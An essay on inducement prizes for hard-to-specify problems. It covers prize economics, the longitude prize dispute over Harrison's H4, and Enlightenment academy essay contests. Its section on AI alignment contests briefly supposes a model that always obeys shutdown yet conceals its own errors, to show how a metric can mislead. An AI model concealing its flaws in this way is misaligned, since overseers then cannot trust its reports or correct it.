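# Inducement prizes for unsolved conceptual problems and what they produce

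## What an inducement prize is and what makes a problem conceptual

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for solving a stated problem and pays only if the judges accept a result. The British Parliament's longitude prize of 1714 is the most famous early case. Sponsors have since offered prizes for a way to preserve food for Napoleon's armies, a transatlantic flight, a private spacecraft and proofs of mathematical theorems. Some have also offered prizes for conceptual problems, where part of the work is finding the right question, definition or framework, so nobody can fully specify a solution beforehand.

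A recognition prize, such as the Nobel Prize, rewards past achievement and, unlike an inducement prize, sets no problem in advance. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil 2006), a paper urging the US government to use inducement prizes more, makes this distinction, but usage varies. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the literature for the funder Open Philanthropy, found no universally agreed typology. Economists often call inducement prizes "targeted" and recognition prizes "blue-sky". *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer 2003) says that the judges of a blue-sky prize may "know it when they see it", which is also true of many inducement prizes for conceptual problems.

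The retroactive prize lies between the two. It pays for particular work already done, partly so that other people will expect similar rewards later. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small fund for AI safety research that opened in 2026, set aside more than $100,000 for such awards in its first year. Nobody applies for them; the fund's manager follows what researchers publish and picks the best. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the aim is to "retroactively reward people who direct their attention towards corrigibility". In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the usual argument for paying afterwards, which is that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be. Owocki, an enthusiast for the method, repeats that argument in *Retroactive Funding* (2026) but counts the quality of evaluation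 among the method's unsolved problems.

### Why pay for results

The usual alternative is a grant, which pays for effort, so the funder has to choose the researcher, and usually the approach, before seeing any result. The Corrigibility Research Fund awards both grants and prizes. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, its first round drew over 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total, and eight people received $132,000 between them. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the fund's manager writes that an applicant's identity was often more informative than the application, and that the final selection rested on a "gestalt impression". The manager also admits that this method gives known people more money than they should get and outsiders less.

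Grants also pay when the work fails. Kalil's example is the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spacecraft. NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million for it, then cancelled the programme after trouble with the fuel tanks. No one expected the company to return the money.

An inducement prize pays only for a result, so the funder does not have to predict who will achieve it or worry that contestants will exaggerate their prospects. In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Most experts thought the flight would need a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, flying alone in a plane with one engine. A grant committee that followed expert opinion would probably have backed someone else.

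Economists make this argument more formally by comparing prizes with patents. Maurer and Scotchmer describe an idea by its value to society in each period, *v*, and the cost of developing it, *c*. A patent holder can capture only a fraction π of that value, so a patent of length *T* (discounted for the delay in receiving the money) is worth π*vT* to its owner. The monopoly price also shuts out some people who would have paid the cost of production, a waste that economists call deadweight loss. If a sponsor instead pays the inventor π*vT* in cash and lets everyone use the invention, the inventor has the same incentive and the deadweight loss disappears.

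The condition is that somebody can establish *v*. The same condition appears in a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, as summarised by Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes. In the model, prizes do better than patents when the funder is well informed about the value and cost of the innovation, and patents do better when the funder is not. For conceptual work, the main alternative to a prize is a grant or a salary rather than a patent. Maurer and Scotchmer remark that even if someone could patent the knowledge that DNA is a double helix, collecting a royalty on every use of it would be hard.

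Prizes shift the risk onto entrants, who must fund their own work. Kalil points out that a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics would be useless if physicists first had to raise billions for an accelerator. Philosophy and mathematics are cheaper, but they still take time. An entrant with a chance *p* of winning a prize *P*, who must give up *c* to compete, breaks even when *pP* = *c*. If an entry takes two months that the author values at $10,000, and one entry in twenty wins, the prize has to be $200,000 before money alone justifies the attempt. Most contests for conceptual problems offer far less, so they depend on entrants who want the reputation or already find the problem interesting.

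### The clear goal and the checkable result

All of this assumes that the sponsor can define success and tell when someone has achieved it. Organisations that run prizes ask about both before they start. At a 2019 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), the British innovation foundation Nesta put "Is there a clear goal?" first among its tests for whether to offer a prize. The European Commission's list included verifying results against objective standards.

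Maurer and Scotchmer explain that checking matters because a sponsor who has already received a good idea has a motive not to pay for it. Entrants know this, so they will trust the offer only if an outside party, such as a court, could enforce it. Maurer and Scotchmer draw on a distinction from the economics of contracts, in which a quality is observable if the people involved can see it, and verifiable if they could also prove it to an enforcer. Three specialists may all see that an essay has advanced its subject but be unable to prove it to a judge. A sponsor who runs prizes year after year can partly make up for this lack of proof with a reputation for paying.

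A sponsor may be unable to state the conditions for winning a prize in fundamental research because, as Kalil concedes, the outcomes of such research are "by definition, unknowable or difficult to quantify in advance". *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams's review of the economics, reports widespread agreement that, for this reason, prizes typically cannot support basic research. Sponsors have still offered prizes for conceptual problems for about three centuries, and have mostly coped with this difficulty by loosening the success criterion, the test that an entry must pass to win.

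### A scale of success criteria

The most precise criterion is a measured quantity. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately financed craft that could carry three people, or a pilot and the equivalent weight, to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A judge can check this with instruments and a calendar. But meeting a measured target does not guarantee that the sponsor gets what it wants. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool won on the technical specifications. Most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997, however, and Whirlpool sold fewer. Williams uses the case to show that an invention can meet all the technical specifications even if few people want it.

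A proof of a stated theorem is nearly as firm a criterion. The Wolfskehl Prize was for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Williams cites it as a case where a criterion fixed in advance causes little trouble. Mathematicians still have to read the proof and can make mistakes, but they agree on what a proof is. They also don't have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving, because the sponsor decided that when announcing the prize.

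An even looser criterion is that a proposal survives all known objections. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked for proposals that got past every counterexample its researchers had already thought of. Entrants could check their work against the published counterexamples, but not against the ones the judges would think of next. A cleverer critic may also later refute a proposal that survives now.

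At the far end are prizes decided by a panel's opinion. The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for "novel contributions" to two problems, received 118 submissions, and in 2023 gave seven of them final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. An outsider applying the "novel contribution" criterion could not have been sure of choosing the same seven. This is discretionary judging, and Williams cites an argument by Michael Kremer and Williams that essentially every way of rewarding innovation leaves someone with something to decide after the fact.

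The looseness of a contest's test is separate from the breadth of its subject. Reinecke (2018), in *General Innovation Competitions*, arranges contests by how narrowly they specify the problem, from a student competition open to anyone with an idea to a fuel-economy prize with thirty-six pages of vehicle requirements. Contests on conceptual problems often have a narrow subject and a very loose test.

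### AI alignment, and how a criterion loosens

Several of these contests concern AI alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on examples or human ratings. Good scores in training do not guarantee how the system will behave in unfamiliar situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no damage in the process and stays answerable to the people in charge of it. It warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Much of the field is experimental, and grants fund a good deal of it. AISI's own programme announced its first 60 awards as its total funding reached £27 million. The field's conceptual problems include goal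 misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Another is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. A third is corrigibility, also known as the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks correction or shutdown.

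Corrigibility shows why a sponsor who starts with a tight criterion tends to end up with a panel. A sponsor might, for example, measure the share of trials in which a model shuts down when told to. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund thinks corrigibility is a broad disposition that includes volunteering one's own flaws, and that many people are wrong to think of it as roughly what this test measures. A model that always shuts down on command but conceals its errors would get a perfect score and, in the manager's view, would not be corrigible. A sponsor who chooses this measure has therefore taken a side in the dispute that the research was supposed to resolve.

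Asking for a theorem works no better, because the sponsor needs a formal definition of corrigibility to state one, and finding that definition may be most of the problem. An entrant who showed that the sponsor's definition was wrong would win nothing, even though that might be the most valuable work in the contest. Requiring proposals to survive objections helps more, since people can often recognise a bad proposal before they can define a good one. But they have to agree on which objections are fatal, and the manager writes that "to a first order, nobody understands corrigibility, including me," and that even the members of a hand-picked research group seem confused about the basics.

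The remaining option is to rely on judges the sponsor trusts, which has its own drawbacks. Challenge Works says every organiser faces a trade-off between rigid rules, which leave no room for an unexpected discovery, and judging that entrants may find too subjective, which can drive them away. Zorina Khan, an economic historian at Bowdoin College, told the National Academies workshop that when panels and administrators decide values and rewards, the process generally lacks transparency and has no means of correcting errors. Buyers will reject a bad refrigerator even if the judges liked it, but an essay that wins because of a fashionable confusion may not face a comparable test for a long time.

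### Counting what a prize caused

Even a contest with excellent winners may have achieved very little. If a sponsor spends $100,000 and receives ten good entries, but seven of the entrants would have written the same thing anyway for a journal or a blog, then the prize's counterfactual effect, meaning what happened only because of it, is three entries. Each good entry appears to have cost $10,000, but each additional one cost about $33,000. The sponsor cannot tell this from the entries alone, because there would be ten good ones whether the prize had caused all of them or none.

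In practice, it is harder to tell how much work a prize caused. Perhaps two of the seven papers came out a year sooner because there was a deadline, which has some value. Perhaps one of the three additional authors put aside an equally good paper on another subject, so the world gained two papers, not three. Small prizes make the effect even harder to judge, if the break-even arithmetic above is right, because the people most willing to enter for too little money are those who were already working on the problem. The difficulty is clearest with retroactive prizes, because the work exists before anyone pays for it. The payment can only have an effect through what researchers expected beforehand or come to expect afterwards.

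Williams sets out the same difficulty with the Archon X Prize for Genomics, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at under $10,000 each. Several firms were already investing in faster sequencing before the announcement, and the sponsors may well have chosen the target because it looked promising. Even if a team had won, nobody could have inferred that the prize caused the advance. To infer that, an evaluator needs a comparison group, such as technologies that had been attracting similar investment but had no prize. Few studies have had one, even for technologies, where evaluators can at least count patents. For a conceptual problem with a few dozen researchers, it is hard to say what the comparison group would be. The obvious substitute is to ask the entrants, as Reinecke did for several business and invention contests, though Reinecke grants that people are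 much better at reporting what they did than why they did it.

The number of entries and the size of the purse are poor guides to whether a contest worked. Four questions are more useful. How did the judges decide, and could anyone else have applied their test? Who entered, and did they include people a grant committee would have missed? Did the winners stay with the problem afterwards, or return to their earlier work? Did the contest bring out new ideas, or only collect ones that specialists already had?

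## The British longitude prize, 1714 to 1773

In 1765 the judges of the British longitude prize accepted that John Harrison's watch had met the target for the top reward, but they held back half the money because they doubted that one accurate watch by one exceptional craftsman amounted to a solution. Harrison thought they had changed the rules after he had won. This dispute arose even though the prize had a numerical target, which is among the firmer criteria for success.

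### The target and the judges

A navigator can work out latitude, the position north or south, from the height of the sun or a star above the horizon. Longitude, the position east or west, is harder because the navigator also has to know the time at a distant reference point. The earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour, so if it is noon on the ship when it is three o'clock in London, the ship is 45 degrees west of London.

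The mathematicians William Whiston and Humphry Ditton campaigned for a public reward, and Parliament passed the Longitude Act in July 1714. It offered three sums, depending on how accurately a method determined a ship's longitude. The Act gave the error limits in geographical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres, or one sixtieth of a degree at the equator. The last two columns convert these limits into the error a clock could have, in total and per day, over a six-week voyage to the West Indies.

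| Reward | Largest error | In degrees | As clock error | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 miles (111 km) | 1 | 4 min | 5.7 s |
| £15,000 | 40 miles (74 km) | 2/3 | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s |
| £20,000 | 30 miles (56 km) | 1/2 | 2 min | 2.9 s |

These conversions hold at the equator. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so at 50 degrees north, near the mouth of the English Channel, a degree covers only about 39 miles and the same clock error causes a smaller error in distance. The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Book spotlight* (2025).

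The Act named 24 Commissioners as judges, among them admirals, politicians, professors and the Astronomer Royal. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, explains that they were to pay half of a reward when they agreed that the method could protect ships within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. But the Act described its aim as a method "practicable and useful at sea", and a majority of the Commissioners also had to decide whether a tested method was "Practicable, and to what Degree of Exactness". Whether a method was practicable was a matter of opinion, unlike distances in miles, which anyone with the right instruments could check.

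### Clocks and the moon

A navigator can know the time in London by carrying a clock set to it, but the clock has to keep going through weeks of rolling, damp and changes of temperature. Harrison explained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that the clock only has to gain or lose the same amount every day, even if it doesn't run at exactly the right speed. Clockmakers call this amount the rate, and a navigator who knows it can correct for it.

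The rival method uses the moon as the clock. The moon circles the sky in about 27 days, so it moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. The navigator measures the angle between the moon and a star, looks up the Greenwich time at which that angle occurs, and compares it with the ship's local time. Because the moon moves so slowly, an error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle puts the time out by nearly two minutes and the calculated position out by about 27 miles at the equator, almost the whole error allowed for the top reward. The method was therefore of little use until someone could predict the moon's position very accurately. Tobias Mayer, a mathematician in Göttingen, produced tables that were accurate enough, and the Commissioners received the first set in 1755.

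A judge could prefer the lunar method on principle, because the moon does not break down, whereas a watch can change its rate in mid-ocean without the navigator knowing. Once astronomers have calculated the lunar tables, a printer can supply them to every ship, but a craftsman has to build each watch. However, the lunar method needs a clear sky, a visible moon and a long calculation. Nevil Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal in 1765, had tried it on a voyage to St Helena. According to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), he saw it as cheaper and better tested than Harrison's watch, and wanted more data before trusting the watch. Harrison attributed this preference to self-interest, calling Maskelyne "deeply interested in the Lunar Tables".

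### Who sent in schemes

The Commissioners did not meet as a group for 23 years. According to Works in Progress, they individually rejected more than a hundred poor proposals in that time. The search for longitude gained a reputation not much better than that of the search for perpetual motion.

Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) find in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that the Act stimulated much activity over the next two decades, but that most of it continued schemes already under discussion before 1714, including clocks, lunar distances, eclipses and variations in the earth's magnetism. Whiston and Ditton, who had lobbied for the reward partly in the hope of winning it, had a more original proposal. They wanted anchored ships to fire signals at set times, so that a passing crew could use the delay between flash and bang to work out its distance from the ship.

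More happened in these years than the lack of meetings suggests. The Astronomer Royal and the Admiralty arranged some sea trials with money from other sources, and Baker notes that most people with a scheme kept approaching the same authorities as before.

Sponsors of open contests hope for entrants like Harrison, a carpenter by trade who had taught himself clockmaking. But specialists recognised him early. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* describes how Edmond Halley, then Astronomer Royal, received him warmly and sent him to the clockmaker George Graham, who showed Harrison's first sea clock to London's scientific community.

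### Grants under the name of a prize

In 1736 Harrison took that clock on a trial voyage to Lisbon. It did poorly on the way out and much better on the way home, when Harrison correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. Eight Commissioners met the following June and agreed to pay him £500 towards an improved clock, half of it in advance. The £500 was five times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary. More payments followed, typically £500 every three or four years, which Royal Museums Greenwich calls "in effect research grants". The total had reached £4,000 by 1760.

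These payments supported failed work that the prize would not have rewarded. Harrison found a fundamental flaw in his second clock and never sent it to sea. He worked on the third for 19 years and struggled to make it accurate enough. The timekeeper he entered for the prize was his fourth, a large watch known as H4 that hardly resembled the three clocks. It grew out of an experiment with a new kind of balance in the early 1750s. If the Commissioners had paid only for success, they would have given him nothing for more than two decades.

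The 1714 Act allowed up to £2,000 for trials, and Parliament later added more. Works in Progress concludes that the small grants were what helped and that the main prize had almost no effect. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so, because Harrison came to London seeking the reward as well as support, and by his own account he had been adapting his clocks for the sea since 1726.

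Mayer fits the sceptical view better. He was born after Parliament passed the Act, and he sent his tables to Britain only after repeated urging from friends. In 1765 the Commissioners, by then known as the Board of Longitude, paid his widow £3,000. They also paid Leonhard Euler, whose equations Mayer had used. From 1767 Maskelyne used the tables to publish the annual *Nautical Almanac*, which spared navigators much of the calculation.

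The Board had spent about £157,000 by the time it closed in 1828. Of this, £53,000 (about a third) went to rewards, £45,000 to publications, £23,000 to expeditions and experiments, and the remaining £36,000 to staff and overheads. These figures are from the historian Derek Howse's breakdown, reproduced in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*.

### The trials of the fourth timekeeper

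Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. The watch lost only five seconds in 81 days, according to the Royal Naval Association's *From wooden clocks to a global Royal Navy* (2021). That is an error of little more than a mile. The Commissioners thought luck might have played a part and ordered a second trial, to Barbados. This time they also tested Mayer's tables and a "marine chair", which Christopher Irwin had designed to keep an observer steady enough to watch Jupiter's moons through a telescope.

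To measure the watch's error, the judges needed to know the longitude of Barbados. Maskelyne sailed ahead in 1763 to determine it from the movements of Jupiter's moons, which observers in different places can time and compare. *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* reports that nine of his observations, compared with five from Portsmouth, placed the island within 8.77 miles of its modern position. That margin is more than a quarter of the 30 miles the top reward allowed.

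In February 1765, the Board confirmed that H4 had kept within the strictest limit. It recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had explained how the watch worked, and the other £10,000, less earlier payments, once other makers had shown they could make similar ones. Parliament made these conditions law that May. The 1714 Act had instead tied one half of the prize to safety near the coast and the other to the voyage. In August, Harrison took the watch apart and explained it, under oath, to Maskelyne and six others. He handed it over in October, and the Board paid him the £7,500 still owing on the first half.

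### Did the judges move the target?

Harrison based his argument on the text of the 1714 Act, which specified the voyage and the permitted error. H4 had satisfied both. In his 1767 pamphlet he granted that the Act gave the Commissioners discretion, but only over which methods looked promising enough to support. He called the voyage the "last grand Test" and said that Parliament, not he, had chosen it. Oxford University Press' *How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) sides with him and notes that earlier Commissioners had encouraged him for decades to work to the original terms. It also suggests that the drafters of 1714 would have rejected a condition about copying, because they wanted to learn whether any method could work. This is a guess, but Parliament could have afforded to pay for a demonstration, since £20,000 was less than half the price of a large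 warship.

The demand for an explanation had more basis in the Act than the demand for copies. The Act offered its reward to whoever should "discover" the longitude, and in the eighteenth century "discover" could mean reveal as well as find. Parliament had also agreed in 1739 to pay Joanna Stephens £5,000 for her secret remedy for bladder stones if she published the recipe and the remedy passed a trial. She knew both conditions, however, before she revealed anything.

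The Board's argument was about the purpose of the prize, since Parliament had asked for a method and the Board had seen only one watch. According to *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017), the Commissioners worried that the success might have been due to chance or to a talent nobody else had, and that even if others could make such watches, they might not be able to make enough of them or sell them at a reasonable price. Two good voyages by the same watch are decent evidence against chance, but almost no evidence about whether anyone else could build it. Prizes for theorems avoid this difficulty, since anyone who understands a proof can use it.

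A further test made the quarrel worse. Maskelyne kept H4 at the Greenwich observatory for ten months from May 1766 and reported that it performed badly. Over one six-week period it gained 11 minutes and 50 seconds, which without correction would put a ship at the equator almost 180 miles out. Harrison replied that he had altered the rate while experimenting with the watch, and that anyone who allowed for a steady gain of about 17 seconds a day would find it within the limits. He had a point, since the method depended on correcting for the rate. However, he calculated the rate afterwards from Maskelyne's figures, excluding the spells of severe frost, whereas a navigator has to know the rate before leaving port. The two sides had not agreed beforehand how to score the test, so the results could not settle their disagreement.

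Better evidence came from a copy of H4 that the watchmaker Larcum Kendall built for the Board. James Cook took it on his second voyage, which began in 1772, and Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude, 1605–1830* records that it was exceptionally accurate. This showed that another craftsman could reproduce the watch. But Kendall's copy cost £500, five times what the Astronomer Royal had earned in a year, and few shipowners could have paid that. H4 never went into regular production. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw later developed simpler and cheaper accurate sea clocks, which came to be called chronometers and were not widely used until the early 1800s. How much these later designs owed to H4 is still in dispute. *The historian and the longitude* describes them as "quite different", while the 2020 article argues that H4 contained several of their essential parts.

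The Board did, then, change its requirements on copying. Harrison could not have known from the published terms that he would have to show rivals how to make his watch before he was paid in full. But the Board was right that passing the published test did not give the navy a method it could use. Harrison suffered because of a fault in the Act, which Baker describes as potentially conflicting in its aims and requirements.

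Harrison appealed to King George III and to Parliament, which voted him £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. The encyclopedia article *Longitude prize* puts his total receipts at £23,065 over 36 years, which is more than the top reward, though the Board never awarded it to him. The following year Parliament replaced the old Acts with a new one that cut the rewards and tightened the criteria (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *Managing, Communicating and Judging Longitude after Harrison, 1774–c. 1800*).

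### How much the prize caused

Burton and Nicholas (2017) provide the best quantitative evidence in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, using data they assembled on the inventors of marine chronometers. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors and that the interim payments helped fund their research. The Act did not forbid winners to take out patents, and many chronometer inventors did, which put their designs on public record and so partly achieved the disclosure that the Board had tried to force on Harrison.

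*Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that the timing of the interim payments had no systematic influence on who entered or on patenting. One possible explanation for both findings is that the grants sustained people already at work, like Harrison, but did not attract new ones. The size of the reward cannot fully explain the chronometer either. Spain, the Dutch Republic and France had all offered longitude prizes before 1714 without getting a usable method, and French clockmakers were making independent advances while Harrison was still arguing with the Board.

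## Philosophical essay prizes of the European academies

The learned academies of eighteenth-century Europe offered medals for answers to questions that no instrument could settle, such as whether the sciences and arts had improved morals. Their committees had to pick a winner without a numerical standard like the one in the Longitude Act. The French committees in particular judged mostly by eloquence, a standard they shared with educated entrants. Jean-Jacques Rousseau won at Dijon by that standard in 1750, but lost there four years later with a more important work.

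### How a contest worked

An academy's members chose a question, advertised it and usually allowed a year or two for replies. Each entrant sent an unsigned essay headed by a motto, usually from a classical author, with a sealed envelope containing the motto and the author's name. After choosing a winner, the jury opened that entrant's envelope and usually burned the others. The winner received cash or a valuable medal, and the academy published the essay, sometimes with others it liked. Lifschitz and Urmann (2026), in *Writing to win the prize*, see these contests as a possible ancestor of blind peer review.

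At the Royal Prussian Academy in Berlin, four classes (medicine and physics, mathematics, philosophy, and philology) took turns setting the prize question. The class that set it also judged the answers, which it knew only by number, according to Kant in the Classroom, a reference site on Immanuel Kant's lectures.

Anonymity kept the judges from favouring friends or famous names, but they could still favour essays they agreed with. Entrants knew this and tried to guess why an academy had asked its question. Lifschitz and Urmann therefore warn against assuming that every prize essay gives its author's sincere view.

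The Académie française started the French contests in 1670, at first to glorify Louis XIV and defend the Catholic faith. The range of topics widened from the 1720s, as provincial academies multiplied and the scientific academies began setting questions in mathematics and physics. In 1732 the Marseille academy asked whether academic prizes were any use, and in 1757 the Dijon academy asked whether it was more useful to study men or books.

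### Who entered

In *The Enlightenment in Practice* (2012), the historian Jeremy Caradonna counted more than 2,000 French contests between 1670 and 1794, with more than 12,000 participants, or about six per contest. Van Ruymbeke and Toti give an average of seven to ten essays per contest in *L'Amérique au concours* (2025). The two figures are compatible if many people entered more than once, and some now-forgotten authors did win repeatedly, usually at their local academy. The number of contests rose from 48 in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 618 in the 1780s.

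The rules of the Académie française invited "all sorts of persons, of whatever nature they may be", but Vardi's review *Jeremy L. Caradonna. The Enlightenment in Practice* (2013) reports that most entrants belonged to the professional middle classes, with a few farmers and artisans and the occasional aristocrat who pursued science as a hobby. Café Lumières' *What Can We Know?* lists junior clergy, lawyers, physicians and university teachers as typical. A serious entry needed classical examples and a command of rhetoric, which people mostly learned through an expensive education. The Dutch societies cared more about useful knowledge, and Shells and Pebbles' *Shortcuts to scholarly distinction* (2018) finds that quite a large number of amateurs competed there alongside professional scholars.

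Women won 49 of the French contests, roughly one in forty, and several won more than once. Most entered for poetry, but Émilie du Châtelet, who later translated Newton into French, competed in a Paris contest on the nature of fire. The academy printed her essay although she did not win. Anonymity protected women only until the jury opened the envelope. Iverson (2004), in *Toutes personnes [...] seront admises à concourir*, contrasts Madame de Montégut, whom the Toulouse academy welcomed, with Mademoiselle Mazarelli, who suffered malicious gossip throughout her career.

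### Rousseau at Dijon, 1750 and 1754

For its 1750 prize, the Dijon academy asked whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Rousseau, then a little-known writer on music, answered that it had done the opposite. He claimed that Egypt, Greece, Rome and Constantinople had all declined as their learning advanced, while the early Persians, the Spartans and the Germans had been ignorant and virtuous. He explained this decline by arguing that the sciences grow out of idleness and vanity and feed a taste for luxury, and that polite manners teach people to hide what they feel, so that nobody knows whom to trust. He made an exception for a few geniuses such as Newton, whom he wanted kings to consult.

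This is weak as history, since Rousseau picked the examples that suited him and a state can decline for many reasons. In the *Confessions*, his autobiography, he called the essay the most poorly reasoned of all his works. But the Dijon academy decided its contests on moral questions by eloquence more than reasoning, and Vardi writes that the academicians admired Rousseau's eloquence without agreeing with him. George Widdicombe's analysis in the University of Oxford's *Writing for the Academy* shows how closely the essay followed the Roman rhetorician Quintilian, whose manual French schoolboys studied. Rousseau opens by establishing his own character and flattering his audience, then gives many ancient examples. He also writes a speech for the Roman general Fabricius, a standard way to show skill in another voice. Several of the judges came from a legal tradition in which an argument's worth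 depended on the authorities supporting it.

Eloquence was a stricter criterion than it may seem, because anyone with the right schooling could tell whether an essay had a proper opening and a moving close. Entrants therefore knew roughly what the jury wanted, which entrants to most modern contests on conceptual problems do not. The drawback was that eloquence didn't show whether an answer was right, and nobody could have checked whether the arts corrupt morals.

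In the next contest Rousseau entered, for 1754, the Dijon academy asked what the origin of inequality among men was, and whether natural law authorised it. His *Discourse on Inequality* imagines the first human beings living alone, with few needs, moved by self-preservation and pity. Differences in strength hardly mattered because they seldom met. Once they settled together, they began to compare themselves with one another, and farming and metalworking made them interdependent and led to private property. The rich, afraid of losing their property, then persuaded everyone else to accept laws that supposedly protected everyone but in practice made inequality permanent. Rousseau concluded that natural law does not authorise social inequality that is out of proportion to people's natural differences.

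The academy gave the prize to François-Xavier Talbert, a canon from Besançon, for a religiously orthodox essay. According to its minutes, the judges did not finish reading Rousseau's second *Discourse*, partly because of its length. French academies still judged essays as speeches, and reading aloud had a fixed place in the contest, as Logbuch Wissensgeschichte's *akademische pruefungspraktiken im transkulturellen vergleich* explains. Rousseau's first *Discourse* was about as long as a speech, but the second fills a short book. He wrote in the *Confessions* that he had been sure it would not win, because academies did not create their prizes for work of that sort. He published it himself in 1755, and it became one of the century's most influential works of political philosophy.

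### Mendelssohn and Kant at Berlin, 1763

The Berlin question for 1763 was closer to what philosophers would now call a technical problem. The Academy asked whether metaphysical truths, especially the first principles of natural theology and morality, could be proved as distinctly as the truths of geometry. If not, entrants were to explain what kind of certainty these truths had and whether it was enough for conviction.

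The winner was Moses Mendelssohn, a largely self-taught philosopher who earned his living in a Berlin silk business. He argued that metaphysics can be as certain as geometry but not as easy to grasp. Both draw out what a concept already contains. But a geometer can draw a figure that shows the relations being studied, while a metaphysician has only words, whose connection with things is arbitrary. The metaphysician must also show that the concepts correspond to something real, and must do so for readers who already have strong opinions about God and duty.

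Kant, then an unsalaried lecturer in Königsberg, came second. He argued that mathematics and philosophy differ in method as well as in clarity. Mathematicians create a concept by defining it, as when they define a cone by rotating a right-angled triangle around one of its sides. Philosophers have to analyse concepts that people already have, such as time, so a definition comes at the end of the work, if at all. Kant therefore thought that philosophers who copied geometry by opening with definitions had begun in the wrong place. He recommended the method Newton had brought to physics, which was to reason from what experience makes certain, even without a complete definition. He thought metaphysics could then become certain enough for conviction, but that nobody had yet written a real metaphysics and that the first principles of morality were still unsettled.

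The Academy announced that Kant's essay had come very close to the winner and deserved high praise. It gave Kant an *accessit*, a certificate of merit, and printed the two essays together in 1764.

The judges had only the essays to go on when they ranked Mendelssohn's above Kant's. Mendelssohn's was more finished, and Kant later described his own as short and hastily written. Much of the interest philosophers now take in Kant's essay comes from his having later written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which he published 17 years after the Academy printed the essay.

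Mendelssohn won the Academy's prize, but this did not make him a member. When the academicians later tried to elect Mendelssohn, who was Jewish, the Academy's royal patron, Frederick II of Prussia, refused to approve the election. Frederick could not veto the prize in the same way because entrants were supposed to be anonymous.

### A prize for both answers, 1780

Frederick intervened more directly in the contest for 1780. He had the Academy ask whether it is useful for the people to be deceived, either by leading them into new errors or by keeping them in the ones they already have. Lim (2017), in *Frederick the Great and Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Philosophy*, traces the question to the king's letters with d'Alembert, a French mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*. The Academy received 42 essays, its largest number for any contest of the century, according to *Do the People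 Benefit from Being Deceived?*

Under an unusual rule, the academicians divided the prize between one essay that answered yes and one that answered no. Rudolf Zacharias Becker, a private tutor, won the half for the negative answer. He argued that human happiness lies in developing one's faculties, and that deception cannot truly benefit anyone because error obstructs this development. The other half went to Frédéric de Castillon, the son of a member of the Academy. Castillon argued that most people cannot take in the whole truth at once, and that a well-meaning ruler may leave a harmless error alone, or replace a serious error with a smaller one, on the way to the truth.

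The two essays disagree less than the contest made it appear. Castillon defended deception as a temporary measure for the people's own good, while Becker argued mainly from what people need in the long run. The rule did not require the Academy to say which of them was right, or how much weight to give the temporary benefit. The reason was probably caution, because the king who had imposed the question also employed the judges. An outsider could therefore learn from the result only that the committee thought both essays were well argued.

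### Schopenhauer at Copenhagen, 1840

Essay contests were past their peak when Arthur Schopenhauer began entering them in his late forties. The French revolutionary government had abolished its academies and their contests in 1793. Elsewhere, recognition prizes gradually replaced prize questions, though the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *a brief history of prize questions* describes the academy's revival of them since 2018.

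In 1839 the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences gave Schopenhauer its gold medal for an essay on whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the will. He argued that it cannot, because looking inward shows only that we can do what we want, not that we could have wanted something else.

The Royal Danish Society of Sciences had meanwhile asked whether the source and foundation of morality lay in an idea of morality given directly in consciousness, and in the analysis of the concepts that follow from it, or in some other principle. Schopenhauer sent in the only entry. He first attacked Kant's ethics, arguing that an unconditional "ought" makes no sense without someone to command it, and that Kant had therefore kept the form of religious law after removing God. He then identified three motives for human action, egoism, malice and compassion, and held that only compassion gives an action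 moral worth, since a person acting from the other two seeks his own good or someone else's harm. He based justice on the compassion that keeps us from injuring others, and kindness on the compassion that moves us to help them. He ended by explaining compassion metaphysically, arguing that the separation between one person and another is in some sense an illusion.

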